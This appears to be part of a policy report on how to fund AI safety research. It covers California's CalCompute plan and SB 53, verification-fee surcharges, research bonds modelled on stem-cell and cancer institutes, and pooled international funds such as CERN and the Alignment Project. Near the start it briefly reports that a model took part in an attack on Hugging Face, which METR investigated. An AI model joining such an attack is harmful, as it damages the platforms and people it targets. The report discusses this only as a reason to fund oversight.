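Someone studying a model's internal workings has to run it many times and record what happens inside. Other researchers deliberately train flawed models to see whether safety tests catch the flaws, or attack a model's safeguards thousands of times. Just loading a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a university group needs at least 13 of them to load one.

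Testing a company's closed model also costs a lot, even though the model runs on the company's own chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model when it investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A model from the same family had taken part in the attack. OpenAI gave METR the access for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An investigator who relies on free access can work only when the company under investigation agrees.

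Public compute would solve part of this problem. Researchers could use it to study open-weight models, but they could run a closed model only if the developer shared its parameters, which most developers guard closely.

### How CalCompute became law without any money

CalCompute is California's plan for a public computing cluster. It first appeared in SB 1047, an AI safety bill whose fees would have paid for regulation but not research. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to a history by the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. The objection did not concern CalCompute, and Senator Scott Wiener put the plan into his narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

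The law requires a plan for CalCompute, but building the cluster would take another decision by the Legislature and much more money. The law's text, available from Counsel Stack, creates a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency to write a "framework" for the cluster. The agency must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The report must cover the cost of building and running CalCompute, possible sources of money, and a process for choosing users and projects.

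Under SB 53, the consortium should place CalCompute within the University of California if possible, in which case the university may accept private donations for it. But the whole section is "operative only upon an appropriation", so the consortium, the deadline and the permission to take donations have no legal force until the Legislature provides money for this purpose. SB 1047 had the same condition, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex. A donor could presumably still buy the university a cluster, since universities regularly accept gifts, but it would not be the one described in SB 53.

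Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* that the governor's May revision of the 2026–27 state budget proposal left CalCompute out. The enacted budget does not seem to have put it back. The chapter covering the Government Operations Agency, California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), lists nothing for CalCompute. It includes $1.3 million for the agency to collect data on federal job-training grants and $1 million to expand Poppy, the state's own AI assistant for government employees.

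The state's deficit can't be the whole explanation. The consortium's members would serve unpaid, so a small appropriation for expenses and staff would have been enough to start the study. Total state spending for the year is $351.7 billion, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report 2026-2027 Budget* (2026). Perhaps lawmakers expected the study to end in a request for hundreds of millions of dollars.

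### The consortium that formed itself

The UC CalCompute Coalition had said on its website that nobody could set up the consortium until the Legislature provided funding. After the May revision, the campaigners set one up anyway. Its director, Daniel Romo, told Fox-Sowell that the Government Operations Agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and people from Empire AI, New York's public computing program.

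This consortium is doing the work described in SB 53, but it is not the body the law calls for. Under the law, the agency's secretary would appoint four members from universities and national laboratories and four technology experts. The speaker of the Assembly would appoint three labor representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint three public-interest advocates. The consortium's members are volunteers who chose themselves. On the charitable funding site Manifund, the group, which also goes by the name CalCompute, describes itself as a nonprofit and "not a government agency". It was asking donors there for $3,700 for AI writing and research tools and $10,000 to rent compute.

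The volunteers still plan to deliver a report by January 1. The state's register of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the Government Operations Agency as responsible for the report and gives no filing date. If the Legislature funded the statutory consortium in 2027, the report's deadline would already have passed, so the Legislature would probably have to amend the law too. It could instead accept the volunteers' report as a substitute and move straight to a bill to build the cluster.

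A new governor takes office within days of the deadline and has to propose a budget by January 10, so the first realistic opportunity to fund CalCompute is probably the May 2027 revision, and no money would arrive before July. CalCompute will also have competition. California's community colleges are asking the state for $21 million next year to develop their own AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). These plans could become part of CalCompute or make it look redundant.

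It is also uncertain how much safety research CalCompute would support. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the cluster's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The law itself refers to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and reserves no computing time for safety. Romo supports independent testing of AI models but called it "such a small aspect" of what his group wants. The group mainly wants to give universities, nonprofits and communities an alternative to commercial AI.

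### A surcharge on safety checks

The Government Operations Agency has since proposed a more specific role for CalCompute. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom had asked the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency's report, published on November 16, recommends a publicly owned cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. Fox-Sowell reports that developers would pay for it through a surcharge on their fees to independent verification organizations.

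Those organizations are outside auditors that the state will certify under SB 813, a law Newsom signed in September 2026. The law lets them charge market rates to the companies they assess. But no developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state has not certified any yet. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria, and Newsom's order moved that deadline up to May 2027.

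While verification remains voluntary, the surcharge would raise little money and make developers slightly less willing to hire a verifier. So the plan depends on another of the report's recommendations, to make independent testing compulsory at every stage from training to release. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) endorses that recommendation, but making testing compulsory would require a new law, and Newsom is about to leave office.

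Even compulsory verification might not raise much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The agency's proposal, as reported, does not come with a rate, so this table tries two:

| Yearly verification fees per developer | Total from five developers | 10% surcharge | 25% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $10 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
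| $10 million | $50 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| $50 million | $250 million | $25 million | $62.5 million |

The middle row seems the most plausible. If an expert AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, $10 million a year would pay for a team of ten at each of the five developers. A 10 percent surcharge would raise $5 million a year, enough to pay for model access for about a dozen investigations on the scale of METR's. That would be useful for testing but not enough to build a large cluster. To raise $100 million a year at the same rate, the developers would together have to spend $1 billion a year on verification.

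The details of the law could shrink these sums further. When a developer gives its verifier free access to a model, as OpenAI did for METR, there is no fee to surcharge unless the law counts the value of that access. The same problem would arise if the state paid the verifiers itself. A bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside any developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), does not specify who would pay them.

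California planned to fund its industrial hemp program with fees, but the industry was too small, and the 2026–27 budget includes $8.4 million of general tax money to cover the shortfall. Frontier developers have far more money than hemp growers, but there are even fewer of them, and a merger or a move to voluntary testing would noticeably reduce revenue from the surcharge.

Because the surcharge would buy computers for university researchers, it would probably count as a tax under Proposition 26 and need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats have held that share of the seats in recent years, so this requirement is a smaller obstacle in California than it would be in most states.

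A surcharge law would also need to let the agency spend the money without a yearly vote, or CalCompute could sit idle while its fund grew. California does this with its cannabis tax, whose receipts are "continuously appropriated" under a 2016 ballot measure. The receipts first cover the cost of regulating cannabis, then research on the effects of legalization, and then youth, environmental and public safety programs. If an AI surcharge law ranked research that high, the research funding would be fairly well protected.

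### What New York and Massachusetts paid for

New York's program, Empire AI, had funding from the start. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2024 as a $400 million consortium of public and private universities, with the cluster at the University at Buffalo. The state would provide up to $275 million, mostly as a one-time capital grant. The universities and private donors, including the Simons Foundation and the investor Tom Secunda, would provide more than $125 million. The first researchers were using a small initial cluster by the end of 2024. In 2025 the state added $90 million, more universities joined, and total funding passed $500 million.

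The universities' contributions probably make Empire AI harder to abandon, because a future governor who cut its funding would upset institutions across the state that had put in their own money. The consortium would also keep any chips it had already bought. But electricity and staff need continuing funding, so a budget cut could leave expensive machines underused.

In December 2024, Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey announced a plan to add AI computing to a data center in Holyoke that several universities already shared. The state and its partners expected to invest more than $100 million over five years, with the state's share coming from borrowing that legislators had approved the month before. Using an existing center requires less construction, which leaves more of the money for chips, but it also gives the universities that run the center a head start in using them.

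Both programs serve AI research in general, including work in medicine and climate science. Neither appears to publish the share of computing time that goes to safety research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory classified about 2 percent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 as safety research. If the same share of Empire AI's original $400 million supported safety work, that would be about $8 million. The estimate is crude because some safety experiments need far more compute than an average paper and others need almost none. Still, it suggests that a state could spend a great deal on public compute and get very little safety research.

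A public computing program can support safety research through its choice of users. The National AI Research Resource pilot, a federal program that lends compute to researchers, made safe and trustworthy AI the topic of its first call for proposals in 2024. CalCompute's framework must include a proposed process for selecting projects, which could reserve a fixed share of computing time for safety research. The volunteers writing the report have listed safety among the uses of the compute they want to rent, along with evaluating models and replicating published results.

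### Chips wear out their usefulness in a few years

A state that buys a cluster will soon need to buy another. Empire AI announced its second machine in 2025, less than a year after the first opened, and expected it to train models about 11 times as fast. Amazon cut the assumed working life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI hardware was changing quickly.

Old chips still suit teaching and research on small models. But safety researchers want to study models close to the frontier, and those keep growing. A cluster bought in 2027 may be large enough for that year's open-weight models but too small for those of 2031.

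Replacing $100 million of hardware every five years costs an average of $20 million a year, before electricity and staff. An endowment earning 4 percent a year could cover the first cluster and all its replacements if it started with about $562 million. This assumes the state spends the same amount on each cluster, adjusted for inflation. Each new cluster would be much more powerful than the last, but it might still fall behind what frontier developers use.

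Renting chips would leave a cloud company with the risk that they become obsolete. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, and needs another $4,000 a year for power and staff. If it lasts five years, owning it costs $12,000 a year. At $2.50 an hour, the same money would rent a chip for 4,800 hours, or 55 percent of the year, so owning is cheaper only if researchers use the chip more than that. If the chip is obsolete after three years, they have to use it more than 79 percent of the time.

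SB 53 limits this choice by requiring CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform". Ownership gives researchers some independence from the big cloud companies and their stakes in frontier AI. It also means one-time money, whether from a budget surplus or a donor, pays for only the first few years. Long-term borrowing suits it even less, because a state that bought chips with a 30-year bond could be repaying it for 25 years after scrapping them.

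## Could voters fund safety research directly, as they have stem cell and cancer research?

Borrowing for 30 years makes little sense for computer chips, but California and Texas have repeatedly borrowed to pay for research itself. Since 2004, their voters have approved almost $26 billion for medical research in six statewide votes. All but $3 billion of it comes from general obligation bonds, which the states repay from general taxes.

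California's voters must approve such a bond before the state can issue it (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2020). The measure sets a maximum sum, and the state sells bonds to investors in batches as the research agency needs money. For stem cell research, the state has usually waited to sell bonds until the agency has picked a round of grant winners (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2019). The state repays investors with interest over the next few decades, mostly from its General Fund, which also pays for schools, prisons and health care.

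A ballot measure usually also limits yearly funding. California's 2020 stem cell measure allows at most $540 million in bond sales a year, so selling the full $5.5 billion takes at least 11 years.

The interest adds a lot to the total. If the state repays a bond in equal yearly amounts, the formula is:

yearly payment = sum borrowed × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 895* (2026) gives figures for a proposed $12 billion science bond at 4.25 percent interest over 30 years. The state would pay about $715 million a year and $21.5 billion in all, or $1.79 for each dollar of research. Most of the extra cost disappears after adjusting for inflation, because the state makes the later payments in dollars that are worth less. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 38* (2026) estimates that an $8.4 billion bond repaid over about 20 years will cost about 10 percent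 more than paying cash, after inflation.

These are the six votes:

| Measure | Research money | Share in favor | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 71 (2004), stem cells | $3.0 billion | 59% | Bonds |
| Texas Proposition 15 (2007), cancer | $3.0 billion | 61% | Bonds |
| Texas Proposition 6 (2019), cancer | $3.0 billion | 64% | Bonds |
| California Proposition 14 (2020), stem cells | $5.5 billion | 51% | Bonds |
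| Texas Proposition 14 (2025), dementia | $3.0 billion | More than two-thirds | General revenue |
| California Proposition 38 (2026), immunology | $8.4 billion | 54% | Bonds |

### California's stem cell institute

Proposition 71 created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) while the federal government was restricting money for embryonic stem cell research. The measure protected CIRM from state politicians unusually well. The Legislature could not amend it for three years, and after that could do so only with 70 percent of the vote in both houses. Lawmakers also had no yearly vote on CIRM's grants.

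Opponents went to court instead. They lost, but their lawsuits delayed operations by more than a year, according to the National Academies. CIRM started work with money from philanthropists and a loan from the state. A new AI safety fund would need similar help if a company or a taxpayer group sued.

The money then flowed steadily. The Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine*, a 2012 review that CIRM requested and paid for, praised how CIRM had used "its guaranteed flow of $300 million a year for 10 years". The review was much more critical of CIRM's governance. The Genetic Literacy Project noted that 13 of the board's 29 members came from institutions that received CIRM grants. The law also reserved seats for particular University of California campuses and disease groups. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said about 90 percent of the grants had gone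 to institutions with someone on the board.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because the board drew on most of the state's leading research universities, which would have won a large share of the grants anyway. But this overlap also made it hard to show that the grants were fair. The Institute of Medicine wanted more independent board members and a clearer separation between overseeing CIRM and running it. It noted that the limits on amending Proposition 71 had shielded CIRM from interference but also made its structure hard to fix. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, had recommended changes in 2009, but CIRM adopted only a few.

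After the 2012 review, CIRM proposed that the 13 members stop voting on grants but still be allowed to discuss them. The 2020 measure enlarged the board to 35. Asking voters for more money was a natural opportunity to make the board more independent, but CIRM's supporters drafted the measure.

By June 2020 CIRM had about $30 million left for grants and had cut its staff from more than 50 to 35, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 14* (2020). That November, a narrow majority of voters approved a new bond to fund it. If one voter in fifty had switched sides, the institute would have had to find another source of money or close. Some of the bond money went to pay the bond's own interest for the first five years, which left less for research. CIRM has since grown, and in 2026 its board advanced a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, the largest in its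 history (CIRM (2026)).

By June 2025, CIRM had approved $4.6 billion in funding and supported 116 clinical trials with more than 4,300 participants, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). In March 2026, more than 21 years after the first vote, a CIRM-funded therapy won federal approval for the first time, for a rare immune disorder called leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I (CIRM (2026)). Many of CIRM's grant winners also had other funding, so it is hard to say how much of this work would have happened without the bonds.

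CIRM's inventions had earned the state about $350,000 by 2020, far less than the $3 billion it borrowed to fund the research. Most public research earns its funder nothing, so the low return doesn't mean the program failed, but it is a reason to distrust campaigns that promise voters a bond with no net cost.

### Texas's cancer institute

Texas has no citizen initiatives, so only the legislature can put a constitutional amendment on the ballot, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2007 voters approved an amendment creating the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) and allowing it up to $300 million a year in bond money. The cyclist Lance Armstrong, a cancer survivor, campaigned for it. Unlike in California, lawmakers still approve CPRIT's spending in each two-year state budget.

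CPRIT drew its scientific reviewers from outside Texas, which should have avoided many of the conflicts that troubled CIRM. But in 2012 its leaders approved about $20 million for a Houston project, led by the MD Anderson Cancer Center, to start companies based on research. The project had received a business review but no scientific review. Alfred Gilman, the Nobel laureate who ran CPRIT's science program, resigned in protest, and dozens of reviewers followed him. CPRIT then disclosed that an $11 million grant to Peloton Therapeutics, a Dallas drug company, had received no review at all.

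State leaders halted new grants in December 2012. Prosecutors opened an investigation and charged one former CPRIT official, whom a jury later acquitted. In 2013 the legislature passed a reform law that replaced the oversight board and added a compliance officer to certify that each grant had gone through review. The law also tightened conflict-of-interest rules and barred grants to CPRIT's own donors. Grants resumed that autumn, after about ten months.

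Texas repaired its institute much faster than California repaired its own, partly because Texas lawmakers controlled the next budget and could amend the statute by ordinary votes. Proposition 71 was designed to prevent that kind of legislative control. The scandal doesn't seem to have hurt CPRIT with voters, since its majority grew from 61 percent in 2007 to 64 percent in 2019. But few Texans vote in these odd-year elections, so the two results may not reflect general opinion.

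CPRIT has awarded more than $3.5 billion and helped Texas institutions recruit more than 300 researchers. One was James Allison, who came to MD Anderson in 2012 and won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for earlier work on immunotherapy. Peloton turned out to be one of CPRIT's best investments. Merck bought the company in 2019 for about $1 billion, and regulators approved its kidney cancer drug in 2021. The drug's success does not justify the missing review, but it shows why a few results are a poor basis for judging a grant program.

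In 2025 Texas voters approved an amendment moving $3 billion from general revenue, rather than borrowed money, into a fund for a Dementia Prevention and Research Institute, modeled on CPRIT. Opponents' court challenge to the election initially held up the money. The institute can spend up to $300 million a year. At that rate, the fund would last ten years without investment income, or about thirteen with a 4 percent return. Spending down an endowment this way avoids interest payments and keeps research from depending on future bond sales, but only a state with a large surplus can do it. Texas had one in 2025, while California has had persistent deficits.

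### One California bond passed and another missed the ballot

Proposition 38 shows how much influence a wealthy backer can have over a research bond. The billionaire Gary Michelson wrote the measure and was by far its largest donor, according to *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research* (Zinshteyn, 2026). The measure gives about half of its $8.4 billion to a single institute, which it does not name. The institute must measure at least 200,000 square feet, have at least $250 million in donations and be affiliated with a University of California campus whose hospitals treat a minimum number of patients. Piedmont Exedra's *Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway* reported that these criteria appeared to fit only one institute in the state, which Michelson co-founded. The campaign denied tailoring the criteria to that institute.

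A council of universities and research institutions will award the other half by competition, but only to its own members. So the measure legally requires the arrangement that reviewers had criticized at CIRM.

Supporters had raised $71.2 million by October 22 and opponents $11,990, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The measure will provide about $118 for research for every dollar supporters raised. A donor who cares about a field could hardly find a better return, which is a reason to expect more such measures, whether or not they serve the public well.

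Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, proposed a broader bond in SB 895. It would fund research in many fields, partly to replace grants that the Trump administration had canceled. A committee cut the bond from $23 billion to $12 billion before the Senate passed the bill 29–9. The bill then stalled in the Assembly and missed the June deadline for the November 2026 ballot.

The bill seems to have stalled because it competed with another bond, not because lawmakers disliked science. The Assembly's priority was an $11.25 billion housing bond, and its supporters feared voters would reject it if another large bond was on the same ballot. Wiener has said he understands that concern, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?*. Lawmakers cut his bill to $5 billion, then reached a deal with Governor Newsom for $7.5 billion and a later vote.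 Newsom has signed the bill, and voters will decide in March 2028, according to UC Irvine's *SB 895*.

The housing bond had itself lost its place on the ballot in 2024, when leaders preferred bonds for schools and climate projects. Supporters of Proposition 38 avoided this competition by collecting signatures. A bond that goes through the Legislature has to compete for a place on the ballot, but it also gets some scrutiny from people who don't stand to benefit from it.

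SB 895 could fund AI safety research, since UC Irvine lists "emerging technologies" among the subjects it would support. Even 1 percent of the bond would be $75 million, several times CAISI's yearly budget. But safety researchers would have to compete with cancer, wildfire and water projects, and nothing published about the bill mentions a share reserved for them. Private research companies could also apply, so some of the money for AI might go to developers.

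A June version of the bill would have protected the program well. It appropriated the bond money continuously, with no yearly vote, and let lawmakers amend the law only by two-thirds votes and only to further its purposes. But a committee that included the state treasurer and the governor's finance director would have decided when to sell the bonds, and could have delayed the sale. Lawmakers amended the bill heavily before passing it, so the final terms may differ.

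### Who would campaign for AI safety research?

All six successful measures were about disease. The official voter guide for Proposition 38 lists support from the Alzheimer's Association, the Michael J. Fox Foundation and the ALS Association, and its argument in favor opens with a cancer survivor whom immunotherapy had saved (California Secretary of State's *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*). Robert Klein, the real estate investor who led the campaigns for CIRM, had a son with type 1 diabetes. When the news site IVN tallied contributions for the 2020 measure, he and his company had given $4.63 million of the $6.57 million raised.

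AI safety research has no patients to campaign for it. Parents whose children have been harmed by chatbots are probably the closest equivalent, and they can be very persuasive. But they mostly want companies to change their products now, and the research most relevant to them differs from research on keeping more capable systems under human control. A campaign built around children might win without funding research on human control.

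The coalition behind SB 895 is a more promising model. The University of California and the union representing its graduate students are often at odds, but both wanted the research money, and they kept working on the bill after it missed the deadline. They would probably also support an AI measure if it paid for university research. They have no special attachment to safety, so the measure would need to define precisely what it funds.

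A rich donor could pay for the rest, and the AI industry has created many. At Proposition 38's ratio, a $1 billion bond would need an $8.5 million campaign, but the real cost would be higher because signature gathering and television time cost about the same for a small bond as for a large one. Frontier developers would have less reason to oppose a bond than a measure like Oldham's, which would have charged them directly, and some might even pay for the campaign.

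That would have both benefits and risks. If a donor with a large stake in an AI company wrote the measure, it could favor a friendly institute or leave out research that might embarrass the company. The Texas rules offer some protection, especially the use of out-of-state reviewers and the ban on grants to donors. But it would be harder to make an AI safety board independent than a cancer board, because the field is small and many of its experts work for developers or for institutions that would apply for the grants.

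### Is it sensible to borrow for this kind of research?

Robert Kaplan, a former associate director at NIH, argued in the Proposition 38 voter guide that bonds suit highways and schools, which last for decades and have predictable benefits, whereas many research projects produce nothing the public can use. He preferred that elected officials weigh research against other needs in the ordinary budget.

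His argument has some force, but CIRM did leave physical assets. More than a third of its first $3 billion went to research facilities, according to CBS News. AI safety research would leave much less behind, because it needs few special buildings, its chips lose most of their value in a few years, and a test designed for the models of 2028 may be useless by 2031. Some findings would last longer, such as a general method for detecting deception in a model, but nobody can promise voters that the research will produce one.

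The better case for borrowing is about timing. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that a research bond moves the cost of today's research onto future taxpayers. If the next few years matter most for making AI safe, people alive afterward will receive much of the benefit, so it seems fair for them to pay part of the cost. A bond also lets a state with no surplus spend quickly, which a perpetual endowment cannot do.

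California could pay for AI safety research by selling $100 million of bonds a year for ten years. At 4.25 percent interest, 30-year bonds would cost the state only $6 million in the first year of repayment, rising to $60 million by the tenth. The research money would then stop, but the state would go on paying $60 million a year for about two more decades, and smaller sums for nine years after that. The total would be about $1.79 billion. Ten-year bonds would cut it to $1.25 billion, although payments would briefly reach $125 million a year. The shorter term suits the research much better, but it makes the bonds less attractive to politicians because it leaves less of the debt for others to repay later.

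A bond can also be slow to start. CPRIT made its first grants more than two years after the 2007 vote, and CIRM had to wait for court rulings. Even if voters approve SB 895 in March 2028, the state will have to set up a council, write rules and review proposals, so researchers may not see any money before 2029.

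## Could countries pool the money, and would they have to pay?

Open safety research also helps countries that didn't pay for it, so each government has some reason to wait for another to fund it. Pooling money spreads the cost. It could also make the funding last longer, because no single election would decide the whole sum.

International bodies collect money in two ways. Members owe assessed contributions under an agreed formula. Voluntary contributions are payments that a government or other donor chooses to make and can stop. When contributions are assessed, members agree on a budget and then divide the cost among themselves. Managers who rely on voluntary contributions learn their budget as pledges arrive, which makes it risky to hire permanent staff or start a ten-year project. Voluntary donors also tend to specify what their money is for.

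### CERN's dues

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model most people have in mind for AI. CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) ties each country's dues to its average net national income over the latest three years with statistics. The basic formula is:

yearly dues = approved budget × member's average income ÷ combined average income of all members

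CERN's council can cap a country's share or reduce it for special circumstances, such as low income per person. Each member has one vote, and a two-thirds majority adopts the budget, so a country can owe money for a budget it opposed. If one economy shrinks, the other members pay a little more and the laboratory's income stays the same. Members owed 1,222 million Swiss francs in 2024 and 1,232 million in 2026, according to CERN. Germany owes 20.4 percent of the 2026 total, Britain 15.1 percent and France 13.0 percent.

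The penalties for not paying are mild. A country loses its vote once its debt exceeds two years' dues, and the council can expel it by a two-thirds vote. A member can also leave by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year.

Spain left CERN at the end of 1968 and rejoined in 1983. CERN had reduced Spain's dues by 50 percent for 1964, 35 percent for 1965 and 20 percent for 1966, but refused another 35 percent cut from 1967, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. Greece fell behind on its dues during its debt crisis but is still a member. In September 2016 the council agreed a settlement that also covered Greece's dues for the next three years, as listed in CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*.

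A large member can do more damage by staying and bargaining than by leaving. In 1996 Germany, short of money after reunification, pressed CERN for lower dues. CERN's council cut every member's contributions by 7.5 percent for 1997 and by somewhat more in later years, just as CERN was committing to build the Large Hadron Collider. CERN had to borrow to finish it.

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's stable, long-term funding to its treaty. The treaty surely helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it lets any member leave in less than two years. When a country leaves CERN, its physicists also lose access to machines it could never afford to build alone. A pool that gave grants for AI safety research would give members no comparable reason to stay, since a country that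 left could still read the papers. Members would have more reason to stay in a pool that bought a large computing cluster and reserved it for their researchers, at least until the chips became obsolete.

### How the nuclear and health agencies lost control of their budgets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and sets safety standards, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. Each member owes a share based on the United Nations scale, which mainly reflects national income. The United States owes about a quarter.

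The IAEA also has a voluntary fund, separate from its regular budget, of roughly €95 million a year to help members use nuclear technology. It sets a target for the fund and tells each country its share, and payments usually reach about 90 percent of the target or more. Countries don't have to pay their suggested share, but having one lets everyone see who has paid less than that.

The agency's nuclear security work has much less reliable funding. For decades the largest payers allowed the regular budget almost no growth after inflation. When the agency expanded its work against nuclear terrorism after September 2001, it had to fund most of the expansion with voluntary contributions. An AI safety body could easily end up in the same position, with dues covering the work its founders had agreed on and work on new risks depending on donors.

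The United States has usually paid its IAEA dues many months late since the 1980s, when it moved the payments into the following fiscal year's budget. In September 1982 it suspended its participation and payments after other members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, and it returned the next year.

Dues stagnated for longer at the World Health Organization (WHO). In the 1970s members' dues, called assessed contributions, provided about four-fifths of its money. Members then froze their dues while donors gave more for the diseases they cared about, and by 2020–21 dues provided only about 16 percent. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps, aiming to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31. They approved 20 percent increases in 2023 and 2025.

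By the time of the second increase, the United States, the largest contributor, was leaving the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The United States had given about $1.28 billion in 2022–23, more than four-fifths of it voluntarily. It could stop the voluntary money at once, but the dues were a legal obligation, and Congress had promised when it approved membership in 1948 that they would be paid before any withdrawal. The United States still left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO had no way to collect the money. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and its staff by more than a fifth.

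An assessed contribution is therefore a debt that no court enforces. Assessment still did some good here, because when the crisis came the remaining governments already had a formula and a timetable for raising their own dues. But if dues had still made up four-fifths of the budget, losing the American share alone would have left a gap of about the same size. The budget is vulnerable because one member pays so much of it, and the cap on the largest share (22 percent on the UN scale) is still high.

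American dues also depend on annual appropriations by Congress, so joining an international fund would not protect the American share from the budget process. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more international organizations.

### Paying in parts instead of cash

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, receives roughly nine-tenths of its construction contributions as components that members build at home. The European Union provides about 45 percent of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States provide about 9 percent each. The members agreed a fixed value for each component, so the member that promised it pays for any overrun.

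Governments like this arrangement because their own companies get the work, but they have still cut funds. The United States quit the project's design phase in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. For fiscal 2008, the administration requested $160 million for ITER and Congress provided $10.7 million. The other members carried on, and the United States delivered its parts later.

The ITER agreement is much stricter than CERN's about withdrawal. No member could leave for the first ten years, and one that leaves still owes its share of construction costs. In-kind contributions continued even after Russia invaded Ukraine. Months later, in late 2022, Russia shipped a giant magnet coil to France. But a reactor needs every part to work, and defects in components from several members helped push the start of research from 2025 to 2034.

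Compute is the natural in-kind contribution for AI safety research, and it avoids ITER's worst problem because one country's chips can replace another's. But its value is hard to measure, because a cloud company that donates credits with a list price of £5 million gives up much less than that, particularly if the chips would otherwise sit idle.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, is the closest thing to an international fund for AI safety research. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project began on July 30, 2025, with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits.

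In February 2026 the total passed £27 million. New contributors had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. These are the contributors:

| Type | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | Britain's AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA (a British agency for high-risk research); the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes |
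| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Charities, research organizations and investors | CIFAR (a Canadian research organization), Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |

Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen, and the average grant can't have been much above £450,000. The winners include two economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how incentives and deliberate forgetting could help control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

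The British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but it doesn't seem to have happened. The fund's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, lists applications as closed and describes a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", though the institute expects to run other academic grant programs.

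British ministers could end the Alignment Project without a vote, since it has no statute or treaty of its own. Each contributor could also decline to pay again, and neither announcement mentions a commitment to later rounds. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21 percent of the total, almost exactly the share of CERN's funding that Germany provides. But Germany would have to give at least a year's notice before it stopped paying CERN.

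The project isn't really a single fund either. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that the CIFAR-run research program of Canada's own safety institute funded two of its researchers, who were among four Canadians chosen. This provides some resilience, because Canada could go on paying its researchers if Britain pulled out. But a country that pays mostly for its own researchers does little to help the others with their costs.

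Letting companies contribute brought in money quickly, but it creates the same conflict of interest as in foundations and industry bodies. The grants mostly pay for general methods, which is less awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic than paying for tests of their models would be. The field is also small enough that conflicts arise even without company involvement. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the grants. As a reasonable safeguard, expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals. California's stem cell institute had much the same problem, and an international fund with permanent money would need clear rules on conflicts of interest from the start.

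### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

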